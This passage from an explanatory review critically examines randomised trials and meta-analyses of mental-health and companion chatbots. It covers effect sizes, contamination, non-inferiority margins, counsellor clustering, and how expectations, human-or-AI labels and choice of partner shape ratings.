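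Loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the groups at any point. With about 78 people in each group, the trial was likely to detect only effects of about 0.45 or more, so Replika may have had a smaller effect in either direction. The chatbot group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a scale from 1 to 5) and after two weeks, but not after three. Talking to Replika may have made people notice what they were missing, or the games may have distracted the comparison group from it. Chance is also a plausible explanation, because the trial tested five measures at up to four time points each.

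### What the pooled trials add

Meta-analyses of these trials give very different effect sizes for depression. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents for promoting mental health* reported g = 0.64 in 2023. A 2026 *Journal of Medical Internet Research* review of 20 trials of generative systems, summarised by Yesil, reported g = −0.21.

Both reviews found a benefit from chatbots. Their effect sizes have opposite signs because the 2023 review counted a fall in symptoms as positive, while the 2026 review counted it as negative. The benefit in the later review is a third of the size. On a PHQ-9 with a standard deviation of 5 points, it would be about 1 point, compared with 3.2 points in the earlier review.

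Other reviews fall between these two. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 trials that used the PHQ-9. Shao and colleagues included only university students and analysed weak and demanding comparisons separately. In this table, positive numbers always mean the chatbot group did better.

| Review | Trials | Effect on depression | 95% interval |
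|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier review listed in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* | 32 | 0.29 | 0.20 to 0.38 |
| *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents for promoting mental health* | 15 | 0.64 | 0.17 to 1.12 |
| Huang and colleagues | 11 | 0.46 | −0.10 to 1.02 |
| *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* | 10 | 0.40 | 0.17 to 0.62 |
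| 2026 review summarised by Yesil | 20 | 0.21 | 0.02 to 0.41 |
| Shao and colleagues, waitlist or similar | 3 | 0.41 | 0.27 to 0.56 |
| Shao and colleagues, another chatbot | 2 | −0.17 | −0.91 to 0.58 |

(The trial counts for the first two reviews and the 2026 review cover all outcomes, so fewer trials may have measured depression.)

The last two rows suggest that the choice of comparison matters a great deal. Chatbots reduced students' depression by 0.41 and their anxiety by 0.44 compared with a waitlist or similar control, but had no detectable advantage on either over another chatbot. The second result comes from only two trials, published in 2014 and 2018. Both compared MYLO, a scripted chatbot that asks questions about a problem, with a version of ELIZA. They provide little evidence about current systems, and the confidence interval is so wide that it includes an advantage of 0.41. It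 is wide partly because two trials give little information about how much results vary between trials. To account for this, the method Shao and colleagues used multiplies the standard error by 12.7 instead of the usual 1.96.

A rough calculation suggests that differences in comparisons alone can't explain the gap between 0.64 and 0.21. Suppose chatbots have an effect of 0.41 against inactive comparisons and none against active ones. A review with equal shares of both would find about 0.21, as the 2026 review did, but a review with only inactive comparisons would still find 0.41 rather than 0.64. The 32-trial review supports this conclusion. Its trials included 13 passive comparisons, 9 active ones and 8 that provided information, and it had already found an effect of only 0.29 in trials published by 2022.

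Part of the gap may be chance. The 2023 figure has a wide interval, and if the two reviews were independent, the interval around their difference of 0.43 would run from about −0.1 to 0.9. The reviews also covered different chatbots and people. So it is reasonable to treat 0.64 as an unusually high estimate, but not to treat the gap as evidence that chatbots have become less effective.

The lower figure is also uncertain. A stricter calculation widened the 2026 review's interval to include zero (−0.04 to 0.46, where positive values favour chatbots). Only 2 of its 20 trials had a low risk of bias, and few followed people for more than three months. The effect on anxiety was 0.14 (interval −0.02 to 0.31). The finding that negative but not positive affect improved may be even less certain, because such results often depend on very few trials. *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational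 agents for mental health intervention* gives this warning about its own findings on affect.

An average can also hide large differences between trials. When Huang and colleagues left out the 2017 Woebot trial, the share of variation between trials not explained by chance fell from 87% to 60%. A small trial that stands out that much is a reason to check the arithmetic. A common mistake is to treat a standard error as a standard deviation. In a group of 30 people, the standard error is about 5.5 times smaller, so this mistake would turn an effect of 0.4 into 2.2. Shao and colleagues left the Woebot trial out of their averages because its published figures did not allow a standard calculation. They also left out the trial of XiaoE because it reported standard errors with adjusted averages.

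Small trials with disappointing results may also remain unpublished. In the review of cognitive behavioural therapy chatbots, smaller trials tended to report larger benefits for depression, which is the pattern that such unpublished trials would produce. The review also estimated that the true effect in a new, similar trial would probably fall between a benefit of 1.09 and a harm of 0.30, so the average benefit of 0.40 is a poor guide to the effect of any particular chatbot.

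Readers should check which comparisons a review allowed before using its pooled figure. Zhang et al. (2025) excluded trials whose comparison group used something with chatbot features, so their result can show whether generative chatbots are better than nothing or a booklet, but not whether they are better than simpler chatbots.

### When the comparison group uses AI anyway

Contamination occurs when people in the comparison group get the tested treatment or something much like it. It is hard to avoid in chatbot trials because anyone with a phone can open ChatGPT. In the Limbic Care trial, 12 of the 218 people assigned to the workbook reported using the app, which was freely available in app stores. That figure doesn't include people who used other chatbots.

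Contamination makes a chatbot look less effective. Suppose a chatbot lowers PHQ-9 scores by 3 points in people who use it. If 80% of the chatbot group use it and 30% of the comparison group use something equally effective, the expected difference between the groups is 3 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 1.5 points. The trial would need four times as many participants to detect this difference as to detect the full 3 points.

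Researchers can forbid the comparison group from using other chatbots for psychological help. Kuta and colleagues did this for the three weeks of their trial, but the published methods describe no check on whether people in the assessment-only group complied. A ban also changes what the trial measures. If people in the comparison group normally talk to ChatGPT about their problems, the result combines the effect of the new chatbot with the effect of taking the old one away. The second effect may not be trivial, since people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks in Kraut and Yang's experiment became less lonely than those who gave them up for a day.

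In most trials, researchers should let people carry on as usual and record what they do, as in the French loneliness experiment. They should ask both groups the same questions before the study and then every week. One useful question is "On how many of the past seven days did you talk to an AI about your feelings or a personal problem?" Follow-up questions can ask which system they used and for roughly how long. Asking only whether someone used AI would also count people who used it for unrelated tasks, such as fixing a spreadsheet.

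These questions might give people in the comparison group the idea of trying a chatbot. Placing them among questions about friends, counsellors, medication, books and other apps makes this less likely. The answers also identify other kinds of help that could affect the result. Kuta and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not ask people to avoid starting psychological treatment during the trial.

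Usage records can supplement people's memories of their chatbot use. A phone's screen-time report shows how many minutes someone spent in the ChatGPT app, but it doesn't show what they talked about, and it misses conversations on a laptop. If the tested app requires an access code, the team can also see whether anyone from the comparison group got in.

People in the comparison group who used a chatbot should stay in the main analysis, because removing them makes the groups less comparable. The Limbic Care researchers removed 12 such people, who may have been the most motivated or may not have been helped by the workbook. Removing so few has little effect. If their PHQ-9 scores differed from everyone else's by 3 points, the group's average would shift by less than 0.2. If 30% of a comparison group had used a chatbot, removing them could, with the same 3-point difference, shift the average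 by almost a point, which is as large as the benefit in the 2026 review.

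## Comparing a chatbot with a counsellor or another person

A student choosing between a chatbot today and a counsellor in six weeks needs to know how much less the chatbot would help her. Trials that compare chatbots with waitlists or booklets don't measure this difference, because a chatbot that beats both may still be much worse than a counsellor.

### What has to match

In a hypothetical trial, half the participants have a 50-minute video call with a counsellor once a week, and the other half get a chatbot they can open at any hour. After two months, PHQ-9 scores have fallen by 3 points with the counsellor and by 4 with the chatbot. The chatbot may have given better advice, but people may also have spent more hours with it, found shameful things easier to type than to say on camera, or got help at midnight, when they needed it most.

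To find out whether it matters that the helper is a program, researchers have to keep everything else the same. Both groups need sessions of the same length and frequency, in the same medium (text or speech) and with the same therapeutic method, and nobody should be able to use the chatbot between sessions. The human helpers' training also matters, because a chatbot that does better than psychology students may not do better than experienced therapists. Participants' beliefs about who is replying can also affect how they respond, so researchers have to decide what to tell them.

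Fully matching the two conditions takes away the chatbot's constant availability, which is one of the best reasons to use it. It also means the counsellor has to type, so she can't use her voice or face and communicates much more slowly. A clinic deciding which service to fund should compare the two as it would actually offer them, though the result won't show which of the differences mattered.

### Why two counsellors are too few

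Some counsellors' clients improve more than others'. Suppose counselling lowers PHQ-9 scores by 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between counsellors' averages. If a team hires two counsellors at random, there is about a one in four chance that both are better than average, and the same chance that both are worse. The pair's average will typically differ from the 3-point average by about 0.8 points (1.1/√2). Recruiting more clients doesn't reduce this error, because it only makes the estimate for those two counsellors more precise. With 20 counsellors, the typical error falls to about 0.25 points.

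The analysis also has to allow for clients who share a counsellor. If n clients are divided equally among counsellors who see m clients each, they provide as much information as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent clients, where ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from the counsellor. With ρ = 0.05, 60 clients of two counsellors are worth about 24 independent clients, while 60 clients of 20 counsellors are worth about 55. The same formula applies to therapy groups, whose members share a leader and affect one another.

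A study that tests one chatbot can draw conclusions about that chatbot, because every user gets the same program. But those conclusions apply only to the version tested, and a claim about chatbots in general would require testing several.

### Human figures from older studies

Counselling is expensive, so some researchers study only chatbot users and take the human figures from earlier work. *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* (Darcy, Daniels and colleagues, 2021) measured working alliance among Woebot users this way. The researchers invited about 177,000 people who had registered three to five days earlier and analysed answers from over 35,000. Roughly four in five invited users are missing from the analysis, probably including many who had already lost interest. The scores may resemble those of therapy patients, but we can't tell from them how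 these users would have rated a therapist.

Comparing symptom scores from separate trials can also mislead, because the participants may have started with different scores. Suppose chatbot users start at 11 on the PHQ-9 and improve by 4 points, while patients in older therapy trials started at 17 and improved by 7. If the population average is 6 and repeated scores correlate at 0.7, regression to the mean alone predicts improvements of 1.5 and 3.3 points. The difference in starting scores would then account for 1.8 points of therapy's apparent 3-point advantage. Randomly assigning people to a chatbot or a counsellor within one trial removes this problem.

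### Non-inferiority, step by step

For a service with a long waiting list, it may be enough that a chatbot is not much worse than counselling. A non-inferiority trial tests this in four steps:

1. The team chooses one outcome and one time of measurement, such as the PHQ-9 after eight weeks.
2. Before collecting any data, it fixes a margin, which is the largest loss it would accept in return for a shorter wait and a lower cost. Here the margin is 2 points.
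3. It randomly assigns people to the chatbot or a counsellor, then calculates the difference between the groups and its 95% confidence interval. In this example, a positive difference means the chatbot did worse.
4. It checks the end of the interval that is least favourable to the chatbot. If even that end is below 2, the trial has shown non-inferiority.

Suppose the chatbot does 0.8 points worse, with an interval from −0.9 to 2.5. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. But the interval also extends past 2, so the chatbot could be worse by more than the team was willing to accept. The trial has shown neither that the chatbot is non-inferior nor that it is worse. If the difference stayed at 0.8, a trial about twice as large would bring the upper end down to 2.

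| Difference (95% interval) | Significant difference? | Conclusion with a margin of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (−0.9 to 2.5) | No | Non-inferiority not shown |
| 0.8 (−0.3 to 1.9) | No | Non-inferior |
| 1.2 (0.5 to 1.9) | Yes, chatbot worse | Non-inferior, though somewhat worse |
| 3.0 (2.2 to 3.8) | Yes, chatbot worse | Worse by more than the margin |
| −1.5 (−2.6 to −0.4) | Yes, chatbot better | Non-inferior, and also better |

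The non-inferiority margin should be well below the benefit of counselling, for example half of it. If counselling lowers scores by only 1.5 points more than no help, a useless chatbot will be about 1.5 points worse than counselling, and it will count as non-inferior in a large enough trial with a margin of 2 points. The team also needs evidence that counselling worked in this trial, which is another reason to include a third group that gets neither counselling nor the chatbot.

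Missed sessions can also make a chatbot wrongly appear non-inferior to counselling. Suppose counselling is 3 points better than the chatbot for people who attend, but half of the counselling group never turn up and do only as well as the chatbot users. The average difference between the groups shrinks to 1.5 points. In an ordinary trial, this would make it harder to show that a treatment works, but here it makes it easier to conclude that the chatbot is good enough. Researchers therefore usually analyse everyone in their assigned groups, then separately analyse only the people who followed the treatment plan. If only the first analysis shows non-inferiority, the claim is weak.

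### Four trials against trained helpers

*A Relational Agent Intervention for Adolescents Seeking Mental Health Treatment* (Chiauzzi, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) describes a planned non-inferiority trial of Woebot against a therapy group for teenagers. *The use of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* (2025) reports a test of the Ukrainian chatbot Friend with 104 women who had anxiety disorders and lived in active war zones. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Kai, a language-model system used in WhatsApp or iMessage, with 977 distressed university students in Israel. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (Huang, Wu and colleagues in Guangzhou, 2026) compares a chatbot with student counsellors for 90 anxious young adults.

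| | Woebot | Friend | Kai | Guangzhou chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use | 5–10 minutes a day suggested, for 4 weeks | Daily | At least 3 times a week suggested, for 12 weeks | Two 1-hour sessions a week for 4 weeks |
| Human help | 1-hour group once a week for 4 weeks | 1-hour session three times a week | 90-minute group once a week for 12 weeks | Two 1-hour sessions a week for 4 weeks |
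| Medium of human help | Video | In person | In person | Text |
| Method | Mainly cognitive behavioural therapy in both | Conventional psychotherapy for the human group | Similar mix of methods in both | Same cognitive behavioural guide for both |
| Human helper | Licensed clinician | Therapist | Licensed psychologist | Trained undergraduate |
| Chatbot available between sessions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

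The chatbots did better when compared with group help than with what appears to have been one-to-one help. Four trials that differ in so many ways can't establish this as a rule, but it would make sense, since people in a group share the helper's attention.

The plan for the Woebot trial set a non-inferiority margin of 2 points on the PHQ-8 after four weeks. It called for at least 172 participants, and the team hoped to enrol 260 to allow for dropouts. According to Hawke and colleagues, the trial covered 141 teenagers and found Woebot non-inferior to the group, but reported neither an effect size nor a significance test. Without a confidence interval, readers can't check the claim. If scores varied as much as the plan assumed, 141 people would give a confidence interval of about 1.6 points either side, so Woebot users could have scored at most about 0.4 points worse on average than the group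 and still met the margin.

The margin is also questionable. To support it, Chiauzzi and colleagues cite a 2016 trial that compared two therapies for adults with depression, but the four group sessions in their own trial may help much less than a full course of therapy. Their trial also had no untreated group to show whether the sessions helped at all.

**Kai.** After 12 weeks, Kai users' GAD-7 scores had improved by 2.10 points relative to the therapy group (95% interval 1.60 to 2.59). However, anxiety in the therapy group had risen by 1.2 points, the same as on the waitlist, so Kai was compared with a treatment that had no detectable effect on anxiety. Therapy sessions lasted 90 minutes and had about 20 participants, so each could speak for at most four and a half minutes on average. Kai users could write whenever they liked and received a plan based on their own answers. Shoshani and colleagues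 acknowledge that access and personalisation may explain part of the difference.

The depression results show why the margin matters. Kai did 0.65 points better than group therapy on the PHQ-9 (0.01 to 1.30), so it would easily count as non-inferior with a margin of 2. The waitlist would also count as non-inferior with that margin, even though it did 1.25 points worse than therapy (0.61 to 1.90).

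The published analysis also seems to treat the 324 people in group therapy as independent. If 5% of the variation in their outcomes came from which therapy group they were in, they would provide only as much information as about 166 independent people, and the intervals should be wider. Kai's advantage on anxiety would easily remain after this correction, but its small advantage on depression would not. The paper calls the trial pre-registered, but data collection began on 10 April 2025 and the registration is dated 12 May.

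On the Hamilton scale, which a clinician scores, anxiety fell by 45% with therapy and 30% with the Friend chatbot. On the Beck inventory, which people fill in themselves, it fell by 50% and 35%. A woman who started at 30 on the Hamilton scale would drop 13.5 points with therapy and 9 with the chatbot. A clinician who knew a woman's group might have scored her more favourably, but this can't explain the similar gap in the women's own answers.

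Therapy had a large advantage because it ran for three hours a week, far more than most services can offer. The result therefore doesn't show how Friend would compare with a weekly appointment. It also doesn't show that Friend works, because the trial had no untreated group.

The Guangzhou chatbot trial is the best matched of the four. The researchers made the chatbot available only at session times and told both groups that they were talking to an AI. In the human group, ten supervised undergraduates with three months of training secretly typed the replies.

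| Group (30 people each) | GAD-7 at start | GAD-7 at week 4 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 7.97 | 6.04 | 1.93 |
| Student counsellors | 9.17 | 5.60 | 3.57 |
| No intervention | 8.77 | 7.97 | 0.80 |

Anxiety fell by 1.64 points more with the counsellors than with the chatbot, but the interval, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from about −0.2 to 3.4. Huang and colleagues conclude from the week 4 scores that neither kind of help was better than no intervention, but this ignores the counsellor group's higher starting point. Anxiety fell by about 2.8 points more with the counsellors than with no intervention (1.0 to 4.6). Regression to the mean may explain a little of this difference, since the counsellors' clients started out most anxious, but the paper's conclusion still seems too pessimistic about the counsellors. Anxiety fell by about 1.1 points more with the chatbot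 than with no intervention (−0.7 to 2.9), so it is unclear whether the chatbot helped.

People rated the benefit of their sessions at 63.7 out of 75 with the counsellors and 54.0 with the chatbot, a large difference (d of about 0.95). A preference for human company can't easily explain the gap, because none of the counsellors' clients said, unprompted, that they suspected they were talking to a person.

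The deception also limited the counsellors. They had practised writing like an AI, and some clients found their style mechanical. In interviews, their clients made 53 comments about slow replies, while chatbot users made none. Counsellors who could write freely might have done better. But the chatbot ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was already dated at the time of the trial in 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

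How the researchers selected these 90 people is a more serious concern. They came from a larger project, and the paper says the team settled the selection criteria in April 2024, after collecting that project's data. But it also says the trial ran from August to October 2024. These statements conflict if they refer to the same data, and choosing participants after a trial can undo the benefits of randomisation.

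### Texting another student

A chatbot can also act as a friend, which makes an ordinary person the natural comparison. Researchers at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-semester student they didn't know. Others texted Sam, a chatbot the researchers had instructed to listen, show empathy and be a supportive friend. The rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

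According to UBC, students reported less negative mood after chatting with the chatbot Sam than after journaling. But 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a person and by only about 2% among those who chatted with Sam or journaled. Only the 9% fall was statistically significant.

Percentages like these are hard to interpret because they depend on where a scale starts. If an average student began at 2 on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, a 9% fall would be 0.18 points. If the same scale ran from 0 to 3, the student would begin at 1, and the same 0.18-point fall would be 18%. Either way, the change is small. Petrova (2026) notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that most of the students were not very lonely to begin with, which left little room for improvement.

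The two kinds of texting were well matched in several ways, including the app used and the number of messages students exchanged, which was about eight to ten a day in both groups. But the human pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they started, which may have helped them trust each other. A fellow student can also suggest lunch or a study group. By the end, a third of the students in the human group had exchanged contact details.

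The experiment therefore compares a chatbot with a possible new friend, which is a realistic choice for a new student. It doesn't show whether a person's messages would reduce loneliness if the two could never meet. A follow-up could pair students from different universities who have no contact beforehand. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, points out that students have many chances to meet people, so a chatbot might be more valuable to someone more isolated, such as an elderly person.

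### What observers' scores leave out

Some researchers have experts score the sessions instead of, or as well as, measuring how clients feel. For cognitive behavioural therapy, they often use the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which was designed to judge human therapists. An observer gives 0 to 6 points for each of 11 skills, such as setting an agenda, understanding the client, pacing the session and assigning homework. The usual threshold for competence is 40 out of 66.

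A high total shows that a session resembled good therapy, but not whether the client did the homework or felt better a month later. Because observers usually score one session at a time, they may also not notice that a chatbot suggests the same breathing exercise every week. A high total can also hide a dangerous mistake, since a chatbot that scores 5 on ten skills and 0 on understanding the client still gets 50, comfortably above the threshold. None of the 11 skills is specifically about responding to suicidal thoughts, so a team has to assess safety separately.

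Comparing a chatbot's total score with a therapist's raises further problems. A chatbot can write several paragraphs in the time a therapist needs to type a sentence, which gives it more chances to display each skill. If the therapist normally speaks, a transcript leaves out her tone of voice and silences. Observers can often recognise a chatbot by its style, so they may know which is which even when the names are hidden. If actors or language models play the clients, the clients have no real problems that could get better or worse.

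Researchers can make the comparison fairer by picking sessions at random, including many therapists and having several observers score each session independently. They still need to measure what happens to the clients. In the British Columbia study, Sam's messages showed more empathy than the human partners' messages, but the students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards another student. The researchers suspect that people feel less lonely partly because they care for someone else, and a scale that scores only the helper's side of the conversation would not measure that.

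## Expectation, choice and the wish to please

People in a randomised trial usually find out which group they are in, and those who get a chatbot may expect more benefit than those who get a booklet. These expectations can change both how people feel and what they tell the researchers.

### Feeling better and saying so

A placebo response is a real improvement that comes from expecting to improve. Demand characteristics are cues from which participants can infer the result the researchers hope for, and they can change people's answers without changing their feelings. A student who signs up to "try our new stress-relief chatbot" may relax because she expects relief, or she may stay as tense as before but report less stress to be helpful.

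Suppose students' mood ratings rise by 1.0 point with a chatbot and by 0.4 with a leaflet. If higher expectations of the chatbot explain 0.2 points of the difference, and the wish to please the researchers explains another 0.1, the conversation itself added 0.3. The students do feel better by the 0.2 points, although a more impressive leaflet might have had the same effect. The 0.1 points are higher ratings without any improvement in mood. Mood ratings can't separate the three effects, so it is worth also recording whether students do something that takes effort, such as starting an overdue essay.

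Disappointment can lower scores in any comparison group, not only a waitlist. For example, someone who hoped for the chatbot but got a booklet may not read it.

Novelty can temporarily raise scores in the chatbot group, because people may enjoy a new app for a week whatever its content. Shirvani and colleagues checked for this by comparing engagement in their self-clone experiment with engagement in a follow-up. Among the 66 people who did both, mean engagement was 21.98 in the experiment and 21.74 in the follow-up. The 95% interval for the change, calculated from the published figures, runs from a fall of 1.3 points to a rise of 0.9, so any drop was small. But people who found their clone dull were probably less likely to return, and a single follow-up can't show whether the appeal lasts for months.

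### Politeness to machines

People tend to soften their criticism of someone when that person asks for it. In 1999, Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney reported that people do the same with computers. Thirty participants worked with a computer and then rated its performance on that computer, on an identical one or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave more favourable and more uniform ratings than the others. A second experiment with 30 people and talking computers had the same result.

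With about ten people per group, these experiments could reliably detect only enormous effects, so they provide little evidence of how large the politeness effect usually is. When Evelien Heyselaar repeated the test with desktop computers in 2023, she found no such effect. She suggested that people treat machines socially only while the technology is new to them. Chatbots are newer than desktop computers and converse far more like people, so her result may not apply to them.

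A chatbot that ends a session with "Did I help you today?" may get a kinder answer than a separate web page would. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning half of the participants to answer in the chat and the other half to answer on the page.

### What people hear beforehand

A one-sentence introduction can change how people rate a chatbot. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) told participants that an AI had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. Zewe explains in *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* that everyone then talked to the same mental health support chatbot. Those who thought it cared about them found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective.

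According to MIT News, most people who were told the chatbot was caring believed it, but fewer than half of those told it was manipulative did. Conversations became more positive over time among people who believed the chatbot was empathetic, and more negative among those who distrusted it. How a chatbot is introduced can therefore change the conversation as well as the ratings afterwards.

The researchers controlled what people heard about the chatbot, but not what they believed. Someone who hears that a chatbot is manipulative and still decides it is kind may be a trusting person who would have rated any chatbot highly. Comparing people by what they heard, rather than by what they believed, avoids this problem.

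Pataranutaporn told ASU News (*Friend or foe?*, 2023) that the effect was stronger with a more sophisticated, more humanlike model. If that pattern has continued, introductions matter more with current chatbots than they did in 2023. Researchers should publish the exact wording of their adverts and instructions, because a chatbot advertised as "caring and proven" is effectively a different treatment from the same chatbot without the advert.

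### The same reply, labelled human or AI

In a label experiment, researchers show people the same text but tell some that a person wrote it and others that an AI did. Any difference in ratings then comes from what people believe about the author.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine such studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional situation of their own and received an AI-written reply. When they thought it came from a person, they found it more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. Labels can therefore change mood scores as well as opinions of the system. In the human-label groups, people who suspected the sender had used AI gave lower ratings.

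Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first of these studies with a newer model and 272 people. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* tested labels on medical advice. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, tested labels on advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending.

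| Experiment | Text | Rating | Advantage of the human label (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | Reply to one's own experience | Empathy | 0.34 |
| Zhao | Reply to one's own experience | Empathy | 0.47 |
| *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* | Medical advice | Empathy | 0.27 |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | Advice to someone else | Sharing the person's emotions | 0.21 |
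| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | Advice to someone else | Overall quality | 0.26 |

Zhao's figure has an interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.7, so it doesn't show that the effect has grown. In the medical study, advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI was rated about as empathetic as advice labelled as AI alone, so a company can't count on avoiding the penalty by saying that a clinician was involved.

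Festor and colleagues conclude that the evidence for a bias against AI is limited. Their first experiment found no significant effect of the label, and their second found one on only two of four ratings. But they used a strict threshold (p below 0.01), and in the first experiment the texts labelled as human had the higher average in all eight comparisons, so the effect was probably small rather than absent. The researchers had also picked texts that sounded especially human, and participants were judging advice to someone else. The label may well matter more when people are told that a machine answered their own confession.

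Interviews suggest why the label matters. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants described chatbots' empathy as "programmed", and most thought a chatbot can't really care. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, one person complained that "the fact that it was a chatbot made it annoying", but another found a message kind despite knowing it was automated.

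People tend to rate replies higher when AI wrote them but lower when they are labelled as AI. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) cites a pooled estimate that people rate AI-written replies 0.54 standard deviations more empathic than human ones. *AI can help people feel heard* (2024) varied the writer and the label separately and found both effects. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that the two effects roughly cancelled out when the labels were truthful, and people felt equally heard by humans and AI. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* found that empathy ratings were highest when people thought a doctor had written a chatbot's reply.

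Much of this research concerns readers of short texts. According to APS Observer's *Teaching* column, the most common design in a 2026 review of 23 studies was to have outsiders rate replies to written scenarios. In a longer exchange, the label can also change what people write. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), students exchanged increasingly personal answers with a partner for 15 minutes. Those who thought the partner was an AI wrote shorter answers and felt less close to it.

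Real users know that they are talking to a chatbot, so a clinic choosing between a chatbot and a counsellor should include the label's effect in the comparison. A researcher comparing the quality of their replies has to give both the same label. The Guangzhou trial used the same label for both, but that AI label may have lowered the counsellors' ratings.

### Getting the partner one chose

Outside experiments, people usually choose whom they confide in. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) had participants repeatedly choose between a human and an AI reply. Participants chose humans more often, but rated the AI replies they received higher than the human ones. Because they always received the kind of reply they chose, the AI ratings came disproportionately from people who were open to AI.

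Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, separated the partner people preferred from the partner they got. In two experiments, 944 people recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. About two thirds preferred the AI. The researchers then assigned each person a partner at random, regardless of preference, told them whether it was an AI or a human, and had the two text for five minutes.

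People who had wanted the AI rated it well above a human partner, by 0.72 points for empathy and 1.22 for satisfaction on scales from 1 to 7. Among people who had wanted a human, the AI had no significant advantage in empathy, enjoyment or the wish to continue, but it scored 0.52 points higher for satisfaction (0.12 to 0.92). The phrase "only when chosen" in the paper's title is therefore slightly too strong.

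The experiments also offer a small test of whether disappointment affects ratings. People with a human partner gave similar ratings whether or not they had wanted one, so missing out on five minutes with the AI evidently didn't bother them much. People who miss out on a month of help they had hoped for might be more disappointed.

Other things favoured the AI. It wrote about 57 words per message, compared with 15 from human listeners. The researchers moved people to the AI group if no human partner turned up within three minutes. They also excluded about 23% of people in human pairs and 11% of the AI group, mostly for broken or very short conversations. Shi and colleagues report that including everyone who had a conversation made little difference.

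These results can't show that choosing an AI makes its support better. Participants were randomly assigned a partner, but they made their own choices, and those who chose the AI already thought it much less judgmental than a human. They might have liked it just as much if nobody had offered them a choice. To test the effect of choosing, a team could ask everyone for a preference, then grant it for a random half and assign the other half by lottery. Among people who wanted the AI and got it, those whose choice was granted and those assigned by lottery should otherwise be alike.

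The random assignment does support another of the paper's findings. After five minutes with an AI, 70.1% of people said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% after five minutes with a human. A trial that lets people switch systems halfway may therefore find that many prefer whichever system they used first.

### Heavy use in the OpenAI and MIT trial

Shi and colleagues also report a four-week study of 981 people, the OpenAI and MIT trial of 2025. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. The finding about choice comes only from the two five-minute experiments.

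Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, detected no significant effect of these conditions on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

An earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, reported several effects, including less loneliness with the voice versions. For that analysis, Fang and colleagues compared people with equal daily use, but the conditions themselves changed how much people used the chatbot. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and users of the expressive voice averaged 6.16. Someone who texts for six minutes a day is therefore unusually keen for a text user, while six minutes is typical for a user of the expressive voice. Comparing the two means comparing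 different kinds of people, which undoes some of the benefit of randomisation.

The absence of significant effects doesn't show that a month of ChatGPT is harmless. Every participant used it, so the trial can only compare versions of the chatbot. The analysis covers 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, partly because the researchers excluded those who missed daily tasks or chatted too little. People who found the conversations unhelpful may be missing from the results.

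The link between heavy use and loneliness is even harder to interpret. Suppose chatbot use has no effect on loneliness. Of 100 people, 30 go through a break-up in the second week, start chatting for ten minutes a day and end the month at 3.0 on a loneliness scale. The other 70 chat for four minutes a day and end at 2.0. The heavy users are a point lonelier, although the chatbot didn't cause the difference. Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't help, because the break-ups came later. In the Ash cohort, by contrast, people who used the app on more days had better outcomes, so correlations between use and outcomes can make a chatbot look either harmful or helpful.

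To find out what heavy use does, researchers have to vary the amount of use at random. For example, they might send daily reminders to a randomly chosen half of the participants. If the reminders add four minutes of use a day and loneliness ends up 0.08 points higher in that group, each extra daily minute adds about 0.02 points, provided that the reminders affect loneliness only by increasing use. The French loneliness experiment and Kraut and Yang's experiment both varied people's use at random, and in each the group that used AI more ended up lonelier. These results are much better evidence of harm than the correlation in the OpenAI and MIT trial.

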